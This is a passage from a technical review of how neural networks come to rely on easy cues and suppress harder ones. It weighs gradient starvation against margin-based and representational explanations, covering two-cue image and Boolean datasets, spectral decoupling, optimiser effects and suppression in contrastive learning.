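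Accuracy fell when the probe had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the probe's weights became about 50 times larger. The information was therefore still present, but in features that had become very small relative to those for the digit. The harder cue is better described as faded than forgotten, although the difference may matter little to someone who fine-tunes the network with ordinary settings.

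Weak representation is poor evidence that a network has not learned a cue. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others even when they have learned to compute all of them. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features but did not remove it. A probe that penalises large weights confounds how well a network has learned a cue with how strongly the network represents it.

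Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained their networks with weight decay, so the faster growth of the digit features that their theory describes may not be the only cause of the fading.

### Slower learning on Boolean data

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), which follows both cues throughout training, reports the opposite result. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions carries the hard cue, which always equals the label, and a separate set carries the easy cue, which agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples. In a typical experiment, the hard cue is the parity of ten positions and the easy cue is the parity of four.

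The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and saw new examples at every step, so it could not memorise them. A simpler easy cue or a higher λ delayed the learning of the hard cue. The delay was small until λ reached about 0.8 and then increased sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the hard cue perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues derive the size of the delay for a network that has learned the easy cue as well as possible but has not begun to learn the hard one. The gradient for the hard cue is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be if the cues were unrelated, which is about a fifth at 95% agreement and a twenty-fifth at 99%. This factor equals the share of the starting pressure that remained in the earlier calculation for Dominoes.

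In these small networks, the researchers could also see from the weights which hidden units had learned which cue. Units that learned the easy cue early almost always kept it, and other units learned the hard cue. Last-layer retraining worked by reducing the weight on the easy-cue units. With parity cues, the average final-layer weight of the hard-cue units was 1.6 times that of the easy-cue units before retraining and 57 times afterwards.

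The evidence that image networks divide in the same way is weaker. Qiu and colleagues fitted separate probes for the two halves of Dominoes on the last layer of a ResNet-50. One probe gave substantial weight to 86 units and the other to 81, with 5 in common. But that layer normally has 2,048 units, so two random selections of these sizes would share between three and four on average. The overlap shows that the cues do not depend on the same units, but it does not show that training separated them.

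Their results are less encouraging with limited data than with unlimited data. They built a harder Dominoes dataset, with cats and dogs as the hard cue and cars and trucks as the easy one, and also tested staircase functions of degree 14 and 10 on 60,000 examples. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on balanced test data.

| Dataset | Agreement of the easy cue | Trained with unrelated cues | Trained with correlated cues | After last-layer retraining |
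|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder Dominoes | 95% | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| Staircase functions | 90% | 88% | 78% | 81% |

Retraining the last layer recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the images and about a third on the staircase functions. The networks had therefore learned part of the hard cue, but the easy cue outweighed it. The rest was probably not learned, though a probe fitted on more balanced data might recover some of it.

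### Why the results differ

How strongly the easy cue correlates with the label explains much of the disagreement. The strongest evidence for unlearned, inherited or faded cues in images comes from training sets in which the easy cue predicted the label perfectly, and the strongest evidence for outweighed cues comes from sets in which it did not. Two groups varied only this correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the photographs became decodable once 1% of the digits were wrong, and Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the late fall in accuracy disappeared when up to 5% of the pairs were mismatched.

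*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar break in the network's own output. With a shortcut added to CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 78.2% when the shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.5, 58.5% at 0.95, and 10.2% (about chance) at 1. This would follow from the factor 4λ(1 − λ), which is small but positive for any imperfect cue.

There are exceptions in both directions. The network trained on stacked MNIST digits learned to tell 7s from 9s although the easy digit predicted the label perfectly, perhaps because the strokes in a 7 or a 9 are so similar to those in a 0 or a 1. Hermann and Lampinen's networks failed to learn the exclusive-or although the easy cue was right only 80% of the time. They had just 256 training examples, and their hard cue was wrong in 10% of cases. A network that can memorise the few examples its easy cue gets wrong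 can fit the training data without learning a difficult rule.

When the easy cue is imperfect, longer training gives the network time to make up for the small gradient. At 99% agreement, it might need about 25 times as many steps, if progress were proportional to the gradient. When the easy cue is perfect, the network learns little more from extra training, and its existing features may fade. The decoded accuracies for Dominoes come from networks trained for 500 passes, so the vehicle cue could have been more decodable earlier in those runs.

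Shape may have become less decodable than in an untrained AlexNet because random filters already reveal a good deal about the shape of a single plain object, so decodability can fall further on Trifeature than on small photographs. Training length does not explain the drop, because those networks trained for at most 90 passes and Hermann and Lampinen kept the version with the best validation accuracy. A penalty on the probe is also an unlikely cause, since they tried 36 combinations of settings for each probe, including some with no penalty.

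In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that architecture and pretraining greatly affect how much a probe can recover about the core cue, while training methods designed to protect minority groups add little to ordinary training. The optimiser can also matter. Vasudeva and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent on their image datasets, including Dominoes.

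Pretraining also changes the baseline. Qiu and colleagues note that probes often decode the core cue very well from a pretrained network before it is trained on the two-cue data. The probe's score after this training should therefore be compared with its score before, because a comparison with random weights would credit the new training with what the network learned in pretraining.

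## Whether gradient starvation is the cause

Gradient starvation explains suppression only if the loss gradient faded before the network had learned the hard cue, and if the network would have learned that cue had the gradient stayed large. Most experiments on two-cue datasets record only which cue the network uses after training, so they don't test either condition. Several other mechanisms could produce the same result.

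### How a fading gradient holds back a second cue

Let m = yz be an example's label times its logit. Researchers also call this the margin, but earlier sections used that word for the distance to the decision boundary. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.5 at the start of training, when m is near 0, about 0.12 at m = 2, and about 0.007 at m = 5.

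Take a linear classifier with two cues that always agree with the label. The easy cue has the value a₁y, the hard cue has the value a₂y, and their weights are w₁ and w₂, so m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Gradient descent with small steps changes the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = a₁/(1 + e^m) and dw₂/dt = a₂/(1 + e^m).

Both rates have the same denominator, so once the easy cue has made m large, the hard cue's weight almost stops growing too. Suppose a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. When m reaches 5, the easy cue contributes 4.5 and the hard cue 0.5. A classifier trained only on the hard cue for the same time would have reached a margin of about 2.6. The easy cue has therefore reduced the hard cue's contribution by about four fifths. The shrinking slope of the loss must be the cause, because the two weights affect each other only through m.

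This classifier still gets a tenth of its logit from the hard cue, whereas Shah and colleagues observed exclusive reliance on the easy one. A hidden layer can widen the gap between the cues' contributions, because each contribution then depends on the product of weights in two layers and so grows in proportion to its current size. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive the growth rate for a ReLU unit whose two layers start in balance. With an input of size s, the unit's contribution u to the logit grows as du/dt = 2su/(1 + e^u).

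Now give each cue a unit of its own, with input sizes s₁ and s₂ and contributions u₁ and u₂. The margin is u₁ + u₂, and both growth equations have 1 + e^m as their denominator. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves

u₂/u₂(0) = (u₁/u₁(0))^(s₂/s₁).

Suppose the easy and hard cues each contribute 0.001 at the start, and the easy cue's input is twice as large. By the time the easy cue's contribution reaches 5, it has grown 5,000-fold, while the hard cue's has grown only about 71-fold, to 0.07. On its own, the hard cue would have reached about 3.5 in the same time. Alongside the easy cue, it would reach 1 only when the easy cue reached 1,000, where the slope of the loss is e^(−1000), so in practice the network never learns the hard cue.

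So a fading gradient is enough to produce nearly complete suppression, at least in a very simple network. But it doesn't explain why the easy cue grew faster initially. In this example, that was due to the input sizes, and the fading gradient then kept the other cue from catching up.

Gradient starvation also isn't needed for a network to rely heavily on the easy cue. The slope of the loss cancelled out of the formula, so the relation between u₁ and u₂ would be the same if the slope had stayed at 0.5 throughout training. The hard cue would then have reached 1 fairly quickly, but the easy cue would have been at 1,000 by then. A probe would find the hard cue in such a network, but the output would still follow the easy one. Starvation may therefore explain why a network never learned a cue, but it is a poor explanation when the network learned the cue and gave more weight to another.

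### Cues that differ in frequency

The theorem for which Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term concerns a rare cue. Every example of one class contains a frequent cue, and a fraction f of them also contain a rare one. Neither cue ever appears in the other class, so either is conclusive. Training stops as soon as the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the probability that the network gives to an input containing only the rare cue is then at most

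1/(1 + e^(−f · log((1 − δ)/δ))).

| Required confidence, 1 − δ | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

If a tenth of the training examples contain the rare cue and the network is trained until its confidence reaches 99.99% on every training example, its confidence on an input with only the rare cue is at most 72%.

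Surprisingly, this bound would hold without any fading. The proof requires only that the frequent cue's weight grow at least 1/f times as fast as the rare cue's. With a constant slope, the frequent cue's weight would grow exactly 1/f times as fast, because 1/f times as many examples contain that cue. The 72% follows from the rare cue's frequency and the stopping rule.

Fading does lower the figure somewhat. In a linear classifier with cues of equal size and both weights starting at zero, solving the growth equations for f = 0.1 gives a confidence of about 66% in the rare cue. Without the frequent cue, the same classifier would be about 99.9% confident in the rare cue after the same training time. Comparing the two runs shows a great deal of starvation in the model, but the theorem does not include this comparison.

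The theorem's bound also places no restriction on MNIST-CIFAR. Both cues appear in every image there, so f = 1 and the bound becomes 1 − δ.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. They made the dogs brighter and the cats darker, then trained a standard deep network on the altered pictures. Its accuracy was 100% on the altered training and test pictures but 43.2% on untouched ones. They conclude that brightness, as the most frequent feature, starved all the others.

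The result is good evidence that the network relied on brightness, but much weaker evidence that frequency explains why. Brightness differs from whiskers and outlines in frequency, but it is also simpler, and the alteration may have made it a very strong signal. The network could also have learned something about the animals' shapes but given it too little weight to affect its predictions. To support the claim about frequency, one would have to brighten only some of the dogs, all by the same amount, and measure how well a probe can identify the animal as the share of brightened dogs rises.

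### Cues that differ in strength

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) replaces frequency with a more general notion of strength. It starts from a linearised network. The weights of an extremely wide network barely move during training, so one can treat each logit as a linear function of the weights, with sensitivities fixed at their starting values.

The definition of a feature then takes three steps.

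1. Write the sensitivities as a matrix Φ, with one row for each training example, and multiply each row by the example's label.
2. Split the result into USVᵀ by singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. Each direction is a feature, and its singular value s is the feature's strength.
3. Read column j of U as a list of how much each example contains feature j. A positive entry means that the feature points to the correct label on that example.

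The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of the examples' margins, each weighted by the example's entry in that feature's column. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if raising s₁² lowers z₂ at the end of training with a penalty on large weights.

This can happen only if the two features share examples. In the case that Pezeshki and colleagues solve, there are two features, and U is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
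|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − ε²) | −ε |
| Example 2 | ε | √(1 − ε²) |

If the coupling ε is zero, each example contains one feature, and learning that feature has no effect on the error on the other example. By their Theorem 2, if the coupling is small and positive and s₁ is greater than s₂, increasing s₁ further lowers the response to feature 2. They also trained a classifier on two data points with ε = 0.6. As they raised s₁ from 2 to 6 and kept s₂ at 2, the response to feature 1 grew and the response to feature 2 shrank.

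The theorem holds for linearised networks, but it is hard to apply to two-cue datasets. The columns of U are perpendicular, so the products of any two columns' corresponding entries must sum to zero, which is impossible if all the entries are positive. Two features therefore can't both point to the correct label on every example. In the table above, feature 2 points to the wrong label on example 1. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the vehicle both indicate the correct label in every image, so they can't be two separate features in the theorem's sense.

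For example, the decomposition of the linear classifier with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1 has a single feature, which blends the two cues in the ratio 3 to 1. Because there is only one feature, no starvation occurs under the definition, even though the easy cue reduced the hard cue's contribution by four fifths.

Another problem is that the theorem describes where training ends, whereas the usual account of starvation describes the order in which features are learned. For a linearised network with a weight penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so any training run that converges ends there, whichever feature it learned first. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they characterise the solutions that training converges to, and that the equations they analyse can follow a different path from ordinary gradient descent and share only its endpoint.

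This brings the theory close to a rival explanation based on margins. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights. A strong cue adds more margin per unit of weight than a weak one, so it gets more of the weight. In the example with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the largest-margin solution has weights in the ratio 3 to 1, the same ratio that gradient descent keeps throughout training. The margin explanation therefore accounts for this ratio without a fading gradient.

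The two accounts differ on whether training history affects the final classifier. If only the final margin counts, a linear classifier that begins with a large weight on the hard cue should eventually reach the same solution as any other. If the fading gradient is the obstacle, that initial advantage should persist. Shah and colleagues found that networks already trained on slabs kept some of their reliance on them after the linear cue appeared, which fits the view that history matters. But their networks were not linear, and their training may have been too short to reach the endpoint that the margin account describes.

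The last difficulty is that the theory assumes a linearised network, which can reweight the features it starts with but can't form new ones. The theory therefore does little to predict whether a network will learn a truck detector. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that the assumption is restrictive and point out that all their experiments used ordinary networks.

### Cues that differ in complexity

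Both cues are present in every example of slab data, but the hard one needs a more complex rule. The data doesn't directly vary the frequency or strength of the cues. Complexity could still affect strength, since a linearised network may have a small singular value for a rule with many bands. Applying the 2020 theory to slabs is a guess unless one first computes the singular values from an untrained network and uses them to predict which slabs it will learn.

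In LSN, the simplified dataset behind the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 for positive ones, so the average of y times that coordinate is zero. A purely linear unit would therefore get no gradient towards using the slab, even at the start of training.

A ReLU unit does get a small push, because it is active on some examples and not on others. Shah and colleagues derive its size for the period in which every example still has a positive hinge loss. Let v be the unit's output weight, w₁ and w₂ its weights on the linear and slab coordinates, and r the combined length of its weights on the noise coordinates. Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Apart from sampling error, one step changes the slab weight in proportion to

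(v/4) · [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/r) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/r)].

The two terms are the probabilities that the unit is active on positive examples with slab values of +1 and −1. These examples push the slab weight in opposite directions, so only the difference between the probabilities affects it. The pushes on the linear weight don't cancel, and it changes in proportion to about v/2. With 50 coordinates and typical random starting weights, the push on the slab weight is about 6% of the push on the linear weight. The network therefore learns the slab slowly from the first step, before any example is close to being fitted.

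As w₁ grows in magnitude, the linear coordinate increasingly determines whether the unit is active. Whatever the slab value, the unit is active on nearly every positive example if w₁ is large and positive, and on almost none if w₁ is large and negative. In both cases the two probabilities in the formula become equal, so the push towards the slab disappears.

If the weights start as in the theorem, there are 50 coordinates, and the noise weights have barely changed, the push falls below a thousandth of its initial size by the time the margin reaches 0.5. At that margin, the slope of the hinge loss is still 1, and even the slope of cross-entropy would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38.

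The easy cue suppresses the hard one here. Without the linear coordinate, w₁ would be zero, and a unit with a positive output weight would respond more strongly to the slab as w₂ grew. But the suppression happens while the loss gradient is at full strength, so starvation can't be its cause. Starvation may play a role afterwards, because once all margins exceed 1, the hinge loss gradient is zero and the slab weight can't recover.

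The slabs used in the experiments take even longer to learn. The 5-slab and 7-slab blocks are symmetric around zero, so no odd power of the coordinate correlates with the label. The two classes also have the same variance, so the square doesn't correlate with the label either, and the lowest power that can is the fourth. Any network that learns simple statistics first would start learning such a hard cue late, whether or not the cue's gradient later fades.

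### Changing the loss

If gradient starvation is the cause, changing the loss but not the data should change which cues the network learns. Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, βz²/2 for each example, where z is the logit and β sets the penalty's strength. In a linearised network, this removes the interaction between features. Informally, a network can reduce the loss on an example by making a more confident prediction from a feature it already uses or by learning a new feature. The penalty grows with confidence, which favours learning the new feature.

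The table compares how strongly different losses push an example towards a larger margin. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

| Loss on one example | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 1 | Push at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, (1 − m)²/2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

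The gradient of plain cross-entropy always favors a larger margin, although it becomes negligible as the margin grows. With the other three losses, the gradient reaches zero at a finite margin, which is about 3.4 for spectral decoupling at β = 0.01. The penalty therefore gives every example the same target margin rather than keeping the gradient from vanishing. A network that relies on one cue will miss this target on examples where that cue is unusually weak or strong.

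The method should therefore fail on LSN. The linear coordinate there is exactly 1 or −1, so it can give every example a margin of 3.4 by itself, leaving no error that learning the slab could reduce. In LMS-5, the linear coordinate varies between 0.1 and 1 in size, so the penalty might make the slabs useful, although a network could instead flatten its response to the linear coordinate. Training on both datasets with this loss would test the prediction and take little compute.

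The hinge and squared-error rows are also relevant to the claim that cross-entropy is responsible. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they avoid gradient starvation. But the gradient of squared error is zero once the easy cue has brought every margin to 1, and Hermann and colleagues also found their bias towards available cues with squared-error loss. Fading gradients may still contribute to suppression under squared error, but in that case the effect is not specific to cross-entropy.

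Pezeshki and colleagues first tried spectral decoupling on two-moon data, in which the classes form two interlocking crescents. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of the crescents. In one, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift left a gap just wide enough for a straight line, and the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ran very close to the data and did not use the vertical coordinate.

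Longer training did not change this, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network) or a different architecture. Spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that was farther from the data on both sides.

We can learn little about the mechanism from the shift in the data, because it changes both how far the horizontal coordinate can lower the loss and which perfect rule is simplest. The change of loss is more informative. The network learned a different rule even though the data, and therefore the simplest perfect rule, stayed the same, which shows that the loss affects which cues a network uses. But this result doesn't show that the penalty works by preventing starvation, since a preference for equal margins would have the same effect.

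They also trained a four-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. Ordinary test accuracy was almost the same, at 92.9% and 92.8%. On images with small adversarial changes, accuracy was 67.7% with the penalty and 30.1% without. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy on such images from 14.3% to 24.9%. These are large improvements in robustness, but nobody had separated the cues in those photographs, so we can't tell from these results whether the network had learned an additional cue.

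### Spectral decoupling on Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST has separate cues, and the result on this dataset looks like strong evidence for gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the two training sets and compared several methods.

| Method | Training accuracy | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
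| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset for invariant risk minimisation, and risk extrapolation is a related method. Unlike spectral decoupling, both require information about which training set each image comes from.

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers also tested them on images with the reversed colour but no digit. The networks trained ordinarily and with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The network trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, as if it had learned no colour rule.

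The networks that had learned the colour rule differed in confidence. The average entropy of their predictions, which is zero for complete certainty, was 0.00 after ordinary training and 0.41 with spectral decoupling. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to the 85% of training images in which the colour is right. When the test images had both digits and reversed colours, ordinary training scored 23.9% and spectral decoupling 67.2%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had therefore still learned the easy cue, but usually followed the digit when the two cues conflicted.

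Pezeshki and colleagues interpret this as relief from starvation, meaning that the network learned the colour and then went on to learn the shapes. But a network free of starvation shouldn't score 68% on this test. The best classifier for the training data goes by colour whenever colour and shape conflict, and it scores 10%. The logit penalty shrinks the best logit for each image towards zero but never changes its sign, so the classifier with the lowest penalised loss on the training distribution also scores 10%.

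The 68.4% must therefore depend on how training proceeded and not just on what the new loss rewards. The researchers disclose that they chose the settings by performance on the reversed colours, as they did for the other methods. The chosen setting switched the penalty on at step 450, around when the network began to overfit. Without the penalty, training accuracy climbed to 91.1%, above the 85% that the colour rule allows, so the network was memorising individual images. Interrupting this memorisation at the right moment seems to leave the digits with more influence than the training data justifies.

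Pezeshki and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as only a probe, showing that their method can offer some control over which features a network learns. A better test of starvation would use the version of the dataset in which the digit has a predictivity of 90% and the pooled colour 77.5%. A network that learned both cues properly and weighed them correctly would then have high accuracy with reversed colours, and researchers could choose the settings without using those test images.

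### Changing the optimiser

Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all gradients slowly shrink to a hundredth of their original size, the steps stay about as large as before. These optimisers should therefore help if a network fails to learn the hard cue only because the gradient is small.

Early results suggest that changing the optimiser does not prevent feature suppression. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on LMS-7 and MS-(5,7) relied exclusively on the simpler cue, both with plain stochastic gradient descent and with two other optimisers. Pezeshki and colleagues found that Adam did not produce a curved boundary on two-moon data. However, Vasudeva and colleagues reported in 2025 that Adam gave higher worst-group accuracy than plain stochastic gradient descent on several image datasets, including Dominoes.

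The growth formula for two hidden units suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Multiplying both growth rates by the same number speeds up training but leaves the relation between u₁ and u₂ unchanged, because the easy cue speeds up along with the hard one. Adam can change this relation only if the two cues depend on different weights, because it then enlarges the steps for the hard cue's weights more than those for the easy cue's. Shah and colleagues rotate their slab data at random, so every weight in the first layer mixes both cues. An image network may process the cues with more separate weights, at least in its later layers.

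The datasets also differ in how reliably the easy cue predicts the label. In the Dominoes images that Vasudeva and colleagues used, the digit matched the label 95% of the time, so the other 5% kept supplying a gradient for learning from the photographs. In LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), no example contradicts the easy cue. Shah and colleagues also stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, and an optimiser that fits the easy cue faster reaches that point sooner. Training with Adam on unrotated slab data, without early stopping and with the easy cue at both 95% and 100%, would separate these explanations.

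A higher learning rate also multiplies every step by the same number, so it should not change the balance between cues as long as the steps stay small enough for the growth equations to hold. Large steps could behave differently, because they can overshoot and make training unstable. Shah and colleagues' search on noisy LMS-7 gives some evidence on this. It covered learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, though the winning setting for one network lists a rate of 1.0. Training stopped after 10 million updates, or earlier if the loss diverged or fell below 0.01.

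The search would have selected any network that had learned the slabs, but it found none. So neither a larger step nor very long training was enough for a network to learn the slabs on that dataset, where the easy cue was uninformative in a tenth of the examples. A simple version of starvation does not easily explain this, since those examples should have kept a strong gradient until the network memorised them.

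### Measurements that would isolate starvation

The gradient for a weight is a sum over training examples. Each example contributes the slope of the loss multiplied by the example's sensitivity, which is how much its margin m would change if the weight changed. For cross-entropy, the slope is 1/(1 + e^m). Gradient starvation means that the slopes become small, whereas in LSN the sensitivities cancel out while the slopes are still large. Measuring the total gradient would not distinguish the two cases.

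An experimenter can distinguish gradient starvation from a limitation in the network's current features by recording both factors for every example during training. At regular intervals, she can recompute the gradient with all the slopes set back to 0.5 and check whether a small step in that direction would increase the network's response to the hard cue. If this step would increase the response at a useful rate but a step along the actual gradient would not, the network is starved. If even the recomputed gradient would hardly change the response, the obstacle is in the network's current features. On slab data and stacked images, she can measure the response by swapping the hard cue while keeping the easy one fixed.

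An experimenter could also test for gradient starvation by training two networks from the same starting weights, one with both cues and one with only the hard cue, and comparing how fast each learns the hard cue. If starvation is the cause, the runs should stay close together while most slopes in the two-cue run are near 0.5, then diverge as the slopes fall. If they diverge earlier, as the formula for LSN implies they should, another mechanism is involved. If both networks learn the hard cue slowly, much of the difference between the cues comes from the hard cue's slow start.

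A direct intervention would restore the slopes during training while holding the easy cue's contribution fixed. Giving every example a larger weight in the loss is not enough, because it would also help the network learn the easy cue. In a network with a separate branch for each half of a stacked image, the experimenter could train the digit branch first, freeze it, and then train the photograph branch in two separate runs. In one run, the loss would depend on the sum of both branches' logits, so the digit would keep the slopes small. In the other, the loss would depend on the photograph branch alone, and the slopes would start at 0.5. Both runs would use the same images, starting weights and capacity for photographs, so a difference in what the photograph branch learns would be due to the slopes.

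With separate branches, the cues can't compete for hidden units, as they may well do in ordinary networks. The experiment would therefore show how much gradient starvation alone can suppress a cue. Repeating the comparison with shared layers, while holding only the digit's contribution to the logit fixed, would show how much of the suppression in an ordinary network remains when the slopes are large.

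Experimenters could also test for starvation by varying the overlap between cues, without changing the network. They could start with a dataset in which half of the images have an informative digit and an uninformative photograph, and the other half have the reverse. If starvation is the cause, there should be little suppression, because learning the digits doesn't reduce the errors on the other half. They could then gradually increase the share of images in which both cues are informative, while keeping the number of informative photographs constant. Starvation should cause more suppression as the overlap grows, because images that the network already classifies by their digits contribute little gradient for learning the photographs. If the cues instead compete for hidden units, there should be considerable suppression even without overlap, since the network has to represent both cues either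 way.

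## Suppression without labels in contrastive learning

Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned to predict labels. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels but can produce much the same result, where a probe trained on the representation classifies the digits almost perfectly and the photographs poorly. Because the loss is different, contrastive learning can be used to check whether this pattern is specific to gradient starvation.

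### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each image, called views, for example by cropping the image and shifting its colours. An encoder network turns each view into an embedding, a vector scaled to length 1. Training pulls the embeddings of two views of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart.

The usual loss is called InfoNCE. Take one view as the anchor. Its positive is the other view of the same image, and its negatives are the views of all the other images in the batch. Let s₊ be the dot product of the anchor's embedding with the positive's, and sⱼ its dot product with the embedding of negative j. The loss for this anchor is

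−log p, where p = e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)).

This is the cross-entropy loss for identifying which candidate comes from the same image as the anchor, where p is the probability given to the correct candidate. The temperature τ sets how sharply p responds to differences in similarity. At a low temperature, the negatives most similar to the anchor dominate the sum. In SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, a batch of 512 images gives each anchor 1,022 negatives, so p is 1/1,023 for an encoder that can't tell images apart.

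In contrastive learning, a cue is predictive if both views of an image share it and most other images lack it. The object in a photograph usually qualifies, but a serial number printed in the corner would too, even though it would be useless for predicting the object's class. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so without random colour changes the encoder can match views by colour and learn less about objects.

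### Adding a competing cue in measured amounts

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets in which they could control how much a competing cue helps to match views. In the first, DigitOnImageNet, they assigned an MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph and pasted nine copies of it at fixed places before creating the views, so almost any crop contains the digit.

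One experiment varied how many different MNIST images the training set used. A single digit image shared by every photograph could not help tell them apart, but with many images, the digit alone could nearly identify the photograph. As the number of digit images grew, probes on SimCLR's representation became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet classes. Changing the batch size or the depth of the network's final layers made almost no difference.

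The digits barely affected an ordinary network trained on the ImageNet labels, which shows that they did not hide the objects. It does not show that labels protect against suppression, because the digits were unrelated to the ImageNet classes. The supervised network therefore had only one predictive cue, while SimCLR had two.

Each training image in the second dataset contains two MNIST digits on a large black canvas. The first is always 20 pixels wide, and the second is between 20 and 80 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues fitted probes to see how well the representation distinguished small digits shown alone.

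| Width of the second digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

This is suppression in the strict sense, because SimCLR learns the small digit well when its neighbour is equally small. At τ = 0.2, a large neighbour reduces the probe's accuracy on the small digit almost to that of an untrained network, which means SimCLR has barely learned the digit, rather than learned it but given it less weight. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout.

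The third dataset, RandBit, attaches a random whole number to each picture as extra binary channels, which the alterations leave untouched. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the picture completely. Fourteen bits have 16,384 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 pictures, there is only about a 6% chance that another picture shares the anchor's number. An encoder that uses only the number can therefore match nearly every pair.

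Chen and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the loss into two parts, one that rewards agreement between views and one that rewards spreading the embeddings evenly. The second part stops improving after a few bits because a batch of a thousand points is too small to show whether the embeddings could be spread any further. Each extra bit would require doubling the batch size, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

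Adding random bits to MNIST digits affected a variational autoencoder much less than it affected contrastive learning. This fits the explanation, since the bits can identify an image but don't contain enough information to reconstruct the digit.

### A dataset in which the digit loses

In the datasets above that contain photographs, as in MNIST-CIFAR, networks favor the digit over the photograph. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports the same result for another combination of MNIST and CIFAR, with probe accuracies of 98% for the digit and 29% for the picture after training with SimCLR.

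A background can also suppress a digit. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) uses Colorful-Moving-MNIST, in which each image shows a digit on a background from STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. Probes on SimCLR's features classified the background with 47.3% accuracy but the digit with only 14.9%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

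The network probably suppressed the single digit because a crop can miss it, whereas every crop contains some background. The two views of a photograph would then often not both contain the digit, so it would be hard to learn this way even though handwritten digits are easy to learn from labels. Pasting nine copies on each photograph removes this problem. Ranking two cues in contrastive learning therefore requires knowing how the views are made as well as what the images contain.

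### What the loss leaves undecided

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define suppression by the distribution of an encoder's embeddings rather than by probes. They treat an image as generated from several independent features, such as colour and shape. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its embeddings is the same for every value of that feature. It distinguishes the feature if different values lead to embeddings that never overlap. Many encoders do neither, because they respond to a feature without completely separating its values.

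*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines suppression more loosely, as a representation's failure to capture at least one feature from a chosen list. Neither definition involves comparing two training runs, so both are closer to "unlearned" than to suppression as this report uses the term.

Using their definition, Robinson and colleagues prove that minimising InfoNCE does not determine which features an encoder learns. They assume an unlimited number of negatives and features whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. An encoder that outputs only the first feature and suppresses the rest would then reach the lowest possible loss, because its embeddings of two views of the same input would always match and its embeddings overall would be spread perfectly evenly. An encoder that outputs only the second feature, and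 so suppresses the first, would reach the same loss.

The situation resembles MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit rule and the vehicle rule both fit the labels perfectly. But the proof assumes that each feature alone can identify every image. Trifeature's ten colours can't do that, so the result doesn't explain why encoders neglect shape and texture on that dataset.

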